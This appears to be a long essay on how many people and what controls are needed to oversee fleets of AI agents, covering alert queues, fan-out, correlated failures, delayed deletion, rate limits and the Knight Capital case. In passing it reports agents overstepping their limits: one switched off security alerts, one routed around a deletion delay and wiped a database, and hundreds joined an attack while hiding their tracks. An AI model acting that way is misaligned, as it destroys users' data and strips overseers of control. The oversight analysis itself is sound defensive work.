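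A monitor could also speed up the second step by summarising what the agent has done. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, notes roughly halved the work a second agent needed to pick up an unfinished task, and a summary might help a person in a similar way. But a summary based on the agent's own explanations may repeat their mistakes and mislead the supervisor. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its monitor reads, so that a persuasive one can't lead the monitor to approve a bad action. The monitor did worse when Anthropic tried leaving them in, along with the results of the tool calls.

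The alert must also reach the person. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include the monitoring notifications and switched off the security alerts. Running the alerts on a system that the agent has no permission to change would be the equivalent of a plant's independent safety system.

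## How many people, and how short a delay, would a real takeover need?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of an agent, and each takes one action every ten seconds. Together they take 100 actions a second, or 8.64 million a day. These figures are invented, but 1,000 is close to the size of Anthropic's DNA search and a tenth of OpenAI's group. The number of people who have to be at work at any moment is

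people = instances × actions per second × share reviewed × seconds per review / utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of their time that reviews take up.

### Staffing for 1,000 agents

If people review every action for 20 seconds and never pause, the company needs

1,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 20 / 1 = 2,000

of them, or two for every agent. This is the number needed to keep up with agents working at full speed. If each agent instead waits for approval, it takes one action every 30 seconds rather than every ten. The company then needs 667 people, but the agents get only a third as much done.

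In twenty seconds, a reviewer could read about 106 tokens, which is roughly one long command and none of the reasoning or files behind it. This assumes the average adult reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents at once. The same paper cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, so keeping up with everything a single agent writes would take six to nine readers.

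The reviewers would also tire quickly. A person who spends 20 seconds on each command reaches the fiftieth approval in 17 minutes, and by the fiftieth approval Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands.

Suppose people review only irreversible actions, and these make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. They would then have 0.8 actions a second to review, which would occupy 16 people if each review took 20 seconds, or 240 if each took five minutes. Twenty seconds may be enough to approve deleting an obviously temporary file. At PocketOS, a reviewer would have had to find out what the storage volume contained and whether it included the backups, which would probably have taken minutes.

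This option also depends on software recognising irreversible actions before they run. If the software missed one in ten, about five irreversible actions a minute would run without review. The 0.8% figure would be far too low for some companies, such as one whose agents mostly send emails to customers.

The last option is to review only alerts. If a monitor flags 0.1% of actions, 60 alerts arrive every ten minutes. At five minutes each, they would take all the time of 30 people, or half the time of 60. The plant norm of one alarm per operator every ten minutes also gives 60 people, but only because we assumed each alert takes five minutes, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

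Keeping 60 people on duty around the clock takes about 250 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness, because each position needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week.

If only one alert in 112 is real, as in the earlier example of an invented monitor, a person who handles an alert every ten minutes would see a real one about every 19 hours on duty, or more than two full shifts.

### Which assumptions matter most

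The formula multiplies and divides its terms, so doubling the number of agents or the length of a review doubles the staff. What matters is how far each assumption could plausibly be wrong. Starting from the 30 fully occupied people who review alerts, and changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | People fully occupied |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Alerts on 0.01% of actions | 3 |
| Alerts on 0.4% of actions, the rate at which auto mode wrongly blocks them | 120 |
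| 20 seconds per alert | 2 |
| Ten minutes per alert | 60 |
| One action every three seconds | 100 |
| 10,000 instances | 300 |

The alert rate and the time per alert have the widest ranges. The alert rates in the table differ by a factor of 40, while planning for half load instead of full load only doubles the number of people needed. A company that wants to save on staff would therefore gain most from a monitor with fewer false alerts.

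Whether cutting the time per alert is just as effective depends on what people stop doing to save that time. Two people could look at every alert if they spent 20 seconds on each, but they could not work out why an agent had acted as it did. They would have to stop it on suspicion or let it continue.

Improving one term can also worsen another. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a team that handles some tasks by hand and others by checking AI output. In this model, AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. It relieves an overloaded team only if it lowers the total demand on people's attention. For instance, if summaries cut the time per alert from five minutes to two and a half, but the company also switches to a more sensitive monitor setting that triples the number of alerts, it needs 45 people instead of 30.

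### Waiting for a free person

Thirty people would be enough only if alerts came at perfectly even intervals and always took five minutes. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, instead treats alerts as a queue with random arrivals and varying review times. A standard formula then gives the average wait:

average wait = chance of having to wait × time per alert / (people on duty − people needed at full load).

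For the 1,000 agents, with an average of five minutes per alert, this gives:

| People on duty | Average wait | Alerts that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |
| 31 | 4 min | 29% |
| 33 | 49 s | 2.4% |
| 35 | 17 s | 0.2% |
| 40 | 2 s | Almost none |

Adding five people to the bare minimum nearly eliminates the wait, if anyone on the team can take any alert. The case for 60 people therefore depends on how much work people can sustain. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would require 43 people.

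Besanson compares the wait with how long someone has to undo an action. If the wait is longer, human review is too slow, however good the reviewer is. In one of Besanson's examples, a purchase of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers. The review has to fit into those ten minutes too, so if it takes five, the manager has to start within the first five. With 31 people on duty, 29% of reviews would start too late.

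The queue formula assumes people review each alert as carefully when they are overloaded as when they are not. In practice they may skim instead. The reviews then get worse without a queue forming, so a company that tracks only its waiting times would miss the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem oversight saturation and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

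Better ordering of the queue can help somewhat. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. An agent with missing information can search for it, ask the person, or do other parts of its task first. Each question delays the others, so scoring every agent separately doesn't always produce the best order. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced a combined measure of delay, search and interruption by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. That is useful, but far smaller than the tenfold reduction in staff from cutting the alert rate tenfold. The measure doesn't include harm, so the result doesn't show that the method would prevent more of it.

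### What happens during the delay

A person can prevent harm only if

monitoring + notification + waiting + human response + stopping < time from the action to the harm.

Suppose the monitor takes five seconds, the notification two, the wait 17, the person five minutes and the stop five seconds. The total is 329 seconds, and the person accounts for 91% of it. An instant monitor would save only five seconds. Network delays matter even less. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between the company's driverless cars and the staff who help them remotely from centres in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad.

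An incident that took nine seconds, as at PocketOS, would leave a person about six seconds to respond, even if monitoring, notification and stopping took only a second each. That is too short to understand the problem. Someone might manage to press a stop button if the rule were to press it at every alert, but following that rule requires no judgement, and software could do it faster.

When a delay is unavoidable, the number of actions that the agents complete in the meantime is

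instances × actions per second × delay.

For the 1,000 agents, if all of them keep running:

| Total delay | Further actions | Per agent | Irreversible, at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 s | 1,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 min | 12,000 | 12 | 96 |
| 5.5 min | 33,000 | 33 | 264 |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 360 | 2,880 |

Two minutes would be very fast for a person who has to understand the problem first, but the agents would take 12,000 more actions in that time. The company would have to stop the whole group within 1.25 seconds to expect no more than one further irreversible action.

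If only one agent is at fault, the numbers are much lower. It takes 12 further actions in two minutes, with about a 9% chance that at least one is irreversible. That estimate assumes the agent's actions are typical, which may not be true of a malfunctioning agent.

### How many agents one person can manage

Researchers in robotics have studied a similar problem for over 20 years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its user ignores it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working well again. The number of robots that one person can manage, which they call fan-out, is

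fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a simple robot drives in one direction for five minutes before an obstacle stops it, and the user needs one minute to redirect it, the user can attend to five other robots while it drives, for a total of six. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later described how to measure this number. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left unattended, to work out how an operator could spend that time on other tasks or robots.

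Each of the 1,000 agents causes an alert about every 10,000 seconds, and each alert takes 300 seconds to review. One person can therefore handle 10,000 / 300 + 1 ≈ 34 agents (the fan-out), so 1,000 agents need about 29 people. The earlier calculation gave 30. The number is slightly lower here because, in the fan-out model, an agent stops while someone deals with it, and a stopped agent causes no alerts.

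The model also assumes that the robots are identical and independent, that the user notices at once when one needs help, and that interaction time stays the same however many robots there are. Olsen and Goodrich doubted the last assumption, because a user who switches to another robot has to work out its situation again, and this gets harder with more robots. They thought the effort of switching was probably the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots could do.

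Fan-out estimates how many AI agents a person can keep working productively, which may be many more than the person can prevent from causing harm. The robot at the obstacle loses time, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep deleting files until someone attends to it.

Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

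In one study, 12 people, most with military or pilot training, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Interactions lasted an average of 82 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

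The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so these differences are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also intended the formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

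In the example with 1,000 agents, if alerts went unnoticed for an average of four minutes, fan-out would fall from 34 to about 19 and the company would need 51 people instead of 29.

People who work with coding agents manage far fewer than 19. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran two to four sessions at once. The developers described losing track of what they had asked for and finding agents that had been waiting for an answer. In a separate experiment, 16 developers completed short programming tasks with and without a dashboard that planned the work, kept records and showed which agents needed attention. The dashboard raised the average peak from 2.3 agents to 3.3, and the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

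*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that 29% of the OpenAI staff using Codex had five or more agents working at once at some point during a week in June 2026. Other users did little parallel work.

These numbers are consistent with a fan-out of 19 or 34, because developers also assign the work, answer questions and check the results. But those tasks teach them what each agent is doing, and someone who only answers alerts starts without that knowledge. With the dashboard, the developers expected to be comfortable supervising four agents. At that ratio, 1,000 agents would need 250 people, which may be closer to the number needed to have someone ready to take over the work as well as stop it.

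Better agents could raise the ratio. Anthropic found that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If sessions and interventions stayed the same length, neglect time rose by roughly 60%. But the remaining interventions may well be the harder ones, as Bainbridge observed of automation in plants.

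### When every copy fails at once

These calculations all assume that the agents' problems are independent. Suppose each agent fails once in 1,000 hours on average, so that a group of 1,000 has one failure an hour. If the failures are independent, ten or more will occur together in only about one hour in 9 million. If they all come from one fault in a shared prompt, all 1,000 agents will fail together about once every six weeks on average, with no failures in between. The average is one failure an hour in both cases, so it is useless for deciding how many people to have on duty.

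A team of 60 people can handle 12 alerts a minute and, at half load, receives six. If a shared fault adds 1,000 alerts at once, the team can handle only six of them a minute on top of its normal load, so clearing them takes almost three hours. An agent at the end of the queue would have taken about 1,000 more actions by then. Starting on every alert immediately would require 1,000 extra people.

Copies of an agent can share the same faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt or unusual case can affect every agent built on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a fault in a widely used model can reach every application that depends on it, including those run by separate organisations. The fault may also lie outside the model. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability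 Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of a template that grants agents too much access. Every agent created from it has the same excess permissions, and checking the agents one by one might not reveal the shared cause.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies make the same mistakes. Agents answered 50 forecasting questions, and the errors of agents using the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean that they always went wrong together). The number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is

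N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation),

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. For 1,000 it gives only about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than a single agent on its own, at 70.2%.

Forecasting is different from running commands, so the exact correlation may not carry over. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on copies of an agent to check each other, or on a monitor built from the same model, which may share the agent's mistake and raise no alert. Using different models helps but doesn't remove the problem, because agents using different models still had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

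Waymo's driverless cars had a failure of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

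The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies would say how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't calculate the assistants' normal workload. A team that copes easily on an ordinary day could still be far too slow during a blackout. If 1,500 cars each asked one question at once, and 70 assistants spent 30 seconds on each, the last car would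 wait about 11 minutes.

A shared cause can also make the problem easier to solve. One diagnosis was enough for all 1,500 cars, because the power was out for all of them. Waymo told its whole fleet in the area to pull over and park, and afterwards began a software update that gives every car information about outages. Similarly, if 1,000 agents have the same faulty prompt, one person could find the fault in five minutes, stop the whole group and correct the prompt once, which would be much less work than dealing with 1,000 unrelated faults.

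I think this argument is right about diagnosis, but it depends on the team recognising the shared cause.

Sixty people may each start on a different alert, like operators who treat the alarms from one failed pump as separate faults. Software that groups similar alerts would help, and someone needs the authority to stop all 1,000 agents based on a few cases. That person also has to accept losing the work of any agents that were behaving well.

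A group stop doesn't repair what the agents have already done. After the blackout, a comment published by Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. Treating each car as a separate case makes this hard. Stopped agents can leave similar problems, such as half-moved records that other agents rely on. If a person needed 30 minutes to sort out each agent's unfinished work, 1,000 agents would take 500 person-hours, or more than eight hours for a team of 60. Agents with a corrected prompt could do some of the repairs if someone first checked that the correction worked.

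### Requirements for four levels of control

Hsu and colleagues classify agents partly by what happens when the agent cannot continue. At one level, a person approves every important action. At the next, the agent works alone and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues write of this level that "the handoff is where the risk resides." At the highest level, the system has to reach a safe state by itself, and a person hears about it afterwards.

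They would judge the level by what people do rather than by the settings. If the records show that reviewers approve almost everything within moments, the agent counts as working alone, even though it formally needs approval. To test reviewers, they suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal, intercepting it before it runs, and measuring how many reviewers catch it.

Reviewing work afterwards needs the fewest people. Spending ten minutes a day on each of the 1,000 agents takes 167 hours a day, or an average of seven people on duty at any time. But a daily review may come almost 24 hours after the action, so it can protect only against harm that someone can still undo by then.

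| Level of control | People on duty for 1,000 agents | Time available | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 2,000 at full speed; 667 if the agents wait | No deadline, if the action waits | Software that holds every action, and regular tests of whether reviewers catch errors |
| Approving irreversible actions | 16 at 20 seconds each; 240 at five minutes each | No deadline, if the action waits | Software that reliably recognises irreversible actions before they run |
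| Answering alerts | 60 at five minutes each and half load | Harm must take longer than about five and a half minutes | Few false alerts, grouping of related alerts, and a stop that works on one agent or all of them |
| Reviewing afterwards | 7 at ten minutes per agent per day | Harm must still be reversible a day later | Complete records, separate backups, and automatic limits on anything that nobody can undo |

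## Can time be created where an agent leaves none?

When a hazard develops too fast for an operator to respond, a plant's equipment brings the unit to a safe state, and the operator works out the cause afterwards. The IAEA requirements that ONR uses as a benchmark also cover this second step. They require instruments to diagnose the plant's condition, controls to bring it to a stable long-term shutdown, and an assessment of how a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse.

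Automatic stops can work for software agents too. Software has an advantage because a hosting company can keep deleted data for as long as it likes before erasing it permanently, while an engineer can't postpone an overflow once a tank is full. A plant's safe state is harder to reproduce in software, because people may not have designed one for the work an agent is doing.

### Approval and delay

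An irreversible action can wait until someone approves it, or it can go ahead after a delay unless someone cancels it. Approval removes the deadline, but someone has to review every action, which took between 16 and 240 people in the earlier example of 1,000 agents. The hosting company Railway reduces this work by batching changes. Abdelwahab explains that its dashboard collects changes to a project in a list that shows what will be different, and none takes effect until the user deploys them. The reviewer can then make one decision about their combined effect instead of approving each change separately.

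A delay needs nobody's attention when the action was correct, so it takes much less of people's time. But if the action was a mistake and nobody notices during the delay, the harm still happens. Delays also suit some actions better than others. A company could hold a supplier's payment overnight with little harm, but a customer in a live chat won't wait that long for an answer. If an agent tries to publish a password, the delay has to come before publication, because strangers may copy the password within seconds.

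The main drawback of delaying deletions is usually the storage it requires. A company that deletes 50 gigabytes a day and keeps the deleted data for 48 hours stores an extra 100 gigabytes. Occasionally someone needs data erased at once, such as personal records that a customer has a right to have removed quickly. Staff then need a way to skip the delay, but the agent shouldn't have permission to use it. Nuclear plants similarly let operators start a safety system early but not cancel one that is still needed.

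### A nine-second deletion held for 48 hours

After an agent erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds, Railway changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it. Since

48 × 60 × 60 / 9 = 19,200,

the window is now 19,200 times as long as the deletion took. A supervisor who needs five and a half minutes to answer an alert could do so more than 500 times over.

Whether 48 hours is enough depends on when someone notices. Suppose an agent deletes a database at 5 pm on a Friday:

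| How people find out | When | Time left to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor alerts a supervisor, who responds | 5:06 pm Friday | Almost 48 hours |
| Customers complain | 9 am Saturday | 32 hours |
| Staff return to the office | 9 am Monday | None; the data went 16 hours earlier |

A 48-hour hold therefore doesn't cover an ordinary weekend. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells a customer that a deleted project can't be recovered after 48 hours because the company keeps no snapshots beyond that. Railway emails the account owner a link to restore the project, but someone has to read the email in time.

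Whether the database stays online during the hold also matters. If it goes offline at once, its users will probably notice within minutes. If it keeps running normally until the hold expires, they may see no sign of trouble until the data is gone.

Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, and it plans to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS problem can't happen again. That may be true of the call the agent made, but there are other ways to destroy a database. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer reports losing a business's bookings, customer details and financial records to a single command inside the database. The customer asked for help 20 minutes later. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards cover its own infrastructure, not commands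 run inside a customer's database, so Railway could only have restored the data from a backup, and the customer had none. The customer doesn't say that an AI agent ran the command, but an agent with access to the database could run the same one.

PocketOS's agent had already got around one delay by using the API instead of the dashboard. Each new protection covers one more route to the data, and it is hard to be sure that no unprotected route is left.

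A separate backup helps whichever route the agent takes. If a company copies its database every hour to another provider, using a key the agent doesn't have, it loses at most about an hour of work. The company pays for the storage, and restoring the copy takes time. A backup can't recall an email or a payment, though. docrocket-mad suggested that Railway's database template should include either an automatic export of this kind or a trigger that catches destructive commands.

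### Limits on rate and scope

A rate limit reduces how much damage an agent can do before someone stops it:

damage = actions per minute × minutes until the stop.

In an invented example, an agent is wrongly deleting 5,000 files at ten a second, and a supervisor needs five and a half minutes to stop it. By then it has deleted 3,300 files, whereas a limit of ten deletions a minute would have kept the loss to 55. If the deletions were correct, though, the same limit would make the job take more than eight hours instead of eight minutes. Because the limit slows useful and harmful deletions equally, it makes sense to apply it only to actions that are hard to undo and let the agent read and search at full speed.

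A limit on each agent isn't enough when there are many agents. A thousand agents, each deleting ten files a minute, would delete 55,000 in five and a half minutes. The company also needs a limit for the whole group, ideally enforced by the storage system they all use.

Rate limits don't prevent a single very large action, such as the PocketOS deletion, but limits on scope can. Railway offers tokens that work only in one project or one environment, such as the test copy. With such a token, the agent's call would have failed. This removes the hazard instead of giving people more time to react. However, someone must decide what access each task needs, and the agent gets stuck if they allow too little.

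When a company changes its agents' prompt or model, it can try the change on a few agents first. Suppose a faulty prompt makes each agent take one harmful action an hour, and people need an hour to notice. Giving the prompt to all 1,000 agents would cause about 1,000 harmful actions, while giving it to ten would cause about ten. The full update takes longer this way, and the trial helps only if the fault shows up during it and somebody is looking for it.

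### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets dealt with machine-speed errors long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

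Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to make this function stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the function.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, and on the missed server it still did. Installing the code in stages gave no protection, because the orders that used the setting didn't start until 1 August.

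From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do any harm.

After the opening, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff could see shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alert when the account exceeded it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

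Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. On average, these grew by

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second.

At that rate, an automatic stop set at $2 million would have acted within a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a practical limit might have needed to be higher. Even at $100 million, the stop would have acted after about 40 seconds.

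People could have stopped the router too, since 45 minutes is longer than the response time recommended for a safety alarm in a plant. But Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, much as the operators at Milford Haven kept their unit running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which brought back the old function and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five and a half minutes would have limited it to about $56 million.

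A rule already required brokers to have automatic limits that would have blocked such orders. Knight had reviewed its compliance and decided that its controls were adequate, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data for live prices, and it fixed only the system involved. After the 2012 losses, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

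### Market-wide trading halts

US exchanges can also halt all stock trading. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. These thresholds were still in force in 2026, according to Bookmap, which sells trading software.

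*Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reported that on 9 March 2020 the market reached the first threshold less than five minutes after opening. Officials would have had little time to discuss whether to intervene, but the exchanges had already decided what size of fall would halt trading. Matt Maley, an equity strategist, told Fortune (2020) that halts let people "step back and re-assess what they're doing", but acknowledged concerns that they could cause more problems. One problem is that investors who urgently need to sell can't do so during a halt.

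A halt for the whole market is a poor defence against an error at one firm. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but that needn't move an index of 500 companies by 7%. A company with 1,000 agents would likewise need a way to stop a single agent as well as a way to stop the whole group.

A stop for agents also shouldn't end automatically after 15 minutes. Traders can use a pause to reconsider, but an agent with a faulty prompt will still have that prompt when the pause ends. The agent should stay stopped until a person has found the cause and allows it to continue.

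### What a stopped agent leaves behind

A trading halt prevents new trades but leaves everyone with the positions they already had. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars in shares it didn't want. ONR expects more of nuclear safety systems. They should bring a plant to a defined stable state, and designers should rely on people as little as possible to keep it there.

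Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, as with the one that had moved 40% of a company's customer records. It can also leave something that others depend on with nothing running it. Suppose an agent adjusts how many servers an online shop uses, and someone stops it at 2 am, when two servers are enough. By 9 am the shop needs ten, and it crashes. The stop may have prevented one problem, but it left seven hours to prevent another. The shop could avoid the crash by having ordinary software switch on ten servers whenever the agent stops. That would waste money overnight, but it would give the shop a designed safe state.

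Database transactions partly solve the problem of unfinished jobs. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent moves each batch of records in one transaction, stopping it can't leave a batch in both tables or in neither. The website still has to work with some records in the old table and some in the new one. Transactions also can't undo actions outside the database. If an agent emails a customer to promise a refund and someone stops it before it makes the payment, the database can't take back the email.

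Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models takes a cautious approach to agents cleaning up after themselves. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test of whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. This caution seems right, because a reversal is a new series of actions by an agent that someone has just stopped, perhaps for good reason. A person, or software that the person trusts, then has to finish the transfer or reverse it.

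### Logs, good states and people

Whoever takes over needs a log of what each agent did. At Knight, the overloaded account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. A company would have the same difficulty if 1,000 agents shared one key and the log recorded only the key.

The agents must also be unable to alter the log. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. A good log can also help with the repair. The Railway customer with no backup was trying to rebuild the lost tables from the database's record of changes.

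The person also needs a known working state to return to. Knight's technicians went back to an earlier version of their software, which contained the fault. The only real way to check a database backup is to restore one now and then and see whether the software runs on it. This also shows how long recovery takes. If restoring the data takes six hours, the company is without it for six hours even after an instant stop.

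Finally, someone must have the skill and access to do the work. If an agent has handled every database migration for a year, the company may have nobody who has done one recently. Bainbridge made the same point about operators losing practice. Staff could carry out an occasional migration themselves to stay in practice. At PocketOS, the problem was access. The founder knew what had happened, but only Railway could recover the data.

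### Rules that require a stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt in a safe state. For many agents, the safe state is harder to provide than the button, because somebody has to work out what it would be. The Act sets no maximum time for the stop. An amendment has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, an ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS may not count as high-risk.

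Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Models must also use only the access a task needs, not hide their actions from human auditors, and stop working alone when their authorisation expires. The expiry rule could protect people who haven't noticed a problem. If an authorisation lasted 30 minutes, the agent would have to stop working alone by then, even if nobody had been watching.

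Microsoft hasn't trained any current models on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. InfoCom reports that the published test examples are synthetic conversations, which are weak evidence of what a model would do halfway through a real file transfer. Neither account mentions how quickly a model must stop.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes his comparison with an emergency brake, which would let an authorised person halt a model at any point in its work. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the brake shouldn't depend on the model recognising its own mistake and that the controls should sit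 outside the model. This is a useful addition to the draft code, which mainly concerns how a model should behave, because even a model that is willing to stop won't do so if the order never reaches it as a command, as happened with OpenClaw.

Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof, human-readable evidence, so that people can reconstruct events without relying on the model's account (quoted in The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan*, 2026). But the post gives no timeline, standard or specific technology for containment, as The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out. It also doesn't specify how quickly the brake should work. A brake that took ten minutes would still let a person stop a model mid-task, but the 1,000 agents in the earlier example would take another 60,000 actions before they stopped.

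The rule that Knight broke avoids this problem. It requires brokers to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach the market, so it doesn't need to specify how fast anyone must react. A rule for AI agents could require software to hold irreversible actions above a certain size until someone approves them. For actions that don't need approval, the rule would need to set a maximum stopping time based on how quickly the harm could develop.

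## When does an AI agent leave people hours or days instead of seconds?

An AI agent leaves people hours or days when something slow has to happen between its action and the harm. A mistake in a program can't affect customers until the company releases the program, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet does nothing until somebody uses it. Plants have both fast and slow hazards too, so the window depends on the hazard rather than on the technology:

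| | Too fast for a person to diagnose | Slow enough for a person to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Process plant | A compressor overheats, as in the xylene plant, where the alarm came too late to count as protection | A tank overfills, with a 38-minute window in the earlier example |
| AI agent | An agent deletes a database in nine seconds | An agent writes faulty code that the company releases three days later |

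The same agent can create both kinds of hazard. Suppose it adds a faulty change to a company's software on Monday morning, and staff need five minutes to withdraw it. They have almost 72 hours to find the fault if the company releases new versions on Thursday mornings, but only five minutes if each change is released automatically ten minutes after it arrives.

A slow hazard can also become a fast one. Knight Capital had about seven years to retest the code it changed in 2005, but the losses then occurred in only 45 minutes.

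### Faulty code, long research runs and altered records

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, a proposal colleagues read and comment on before someone merges it into the main version. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Spending five minutes on each of the agents' 110 million pull requests would take about 57,000 people working 160 hours each that month. A pull request can usually wait for days without harming anyone, so the difficulty is the amount of reading.

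In a long research run, errors accumulate because later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose an agent works for 48 hours and has a 2% chance each hour of making a mistake that spoils everything after it. The chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.98^48 ≈ 62%.

If an agent makes a mistake three hours into a 48-hour task and a person checks only at the end, the last 45 hours of work are worthless. A check every eight hours could have limited the loss to five hours. The greater danger is that nobody finds the mistake and people rely on the result.

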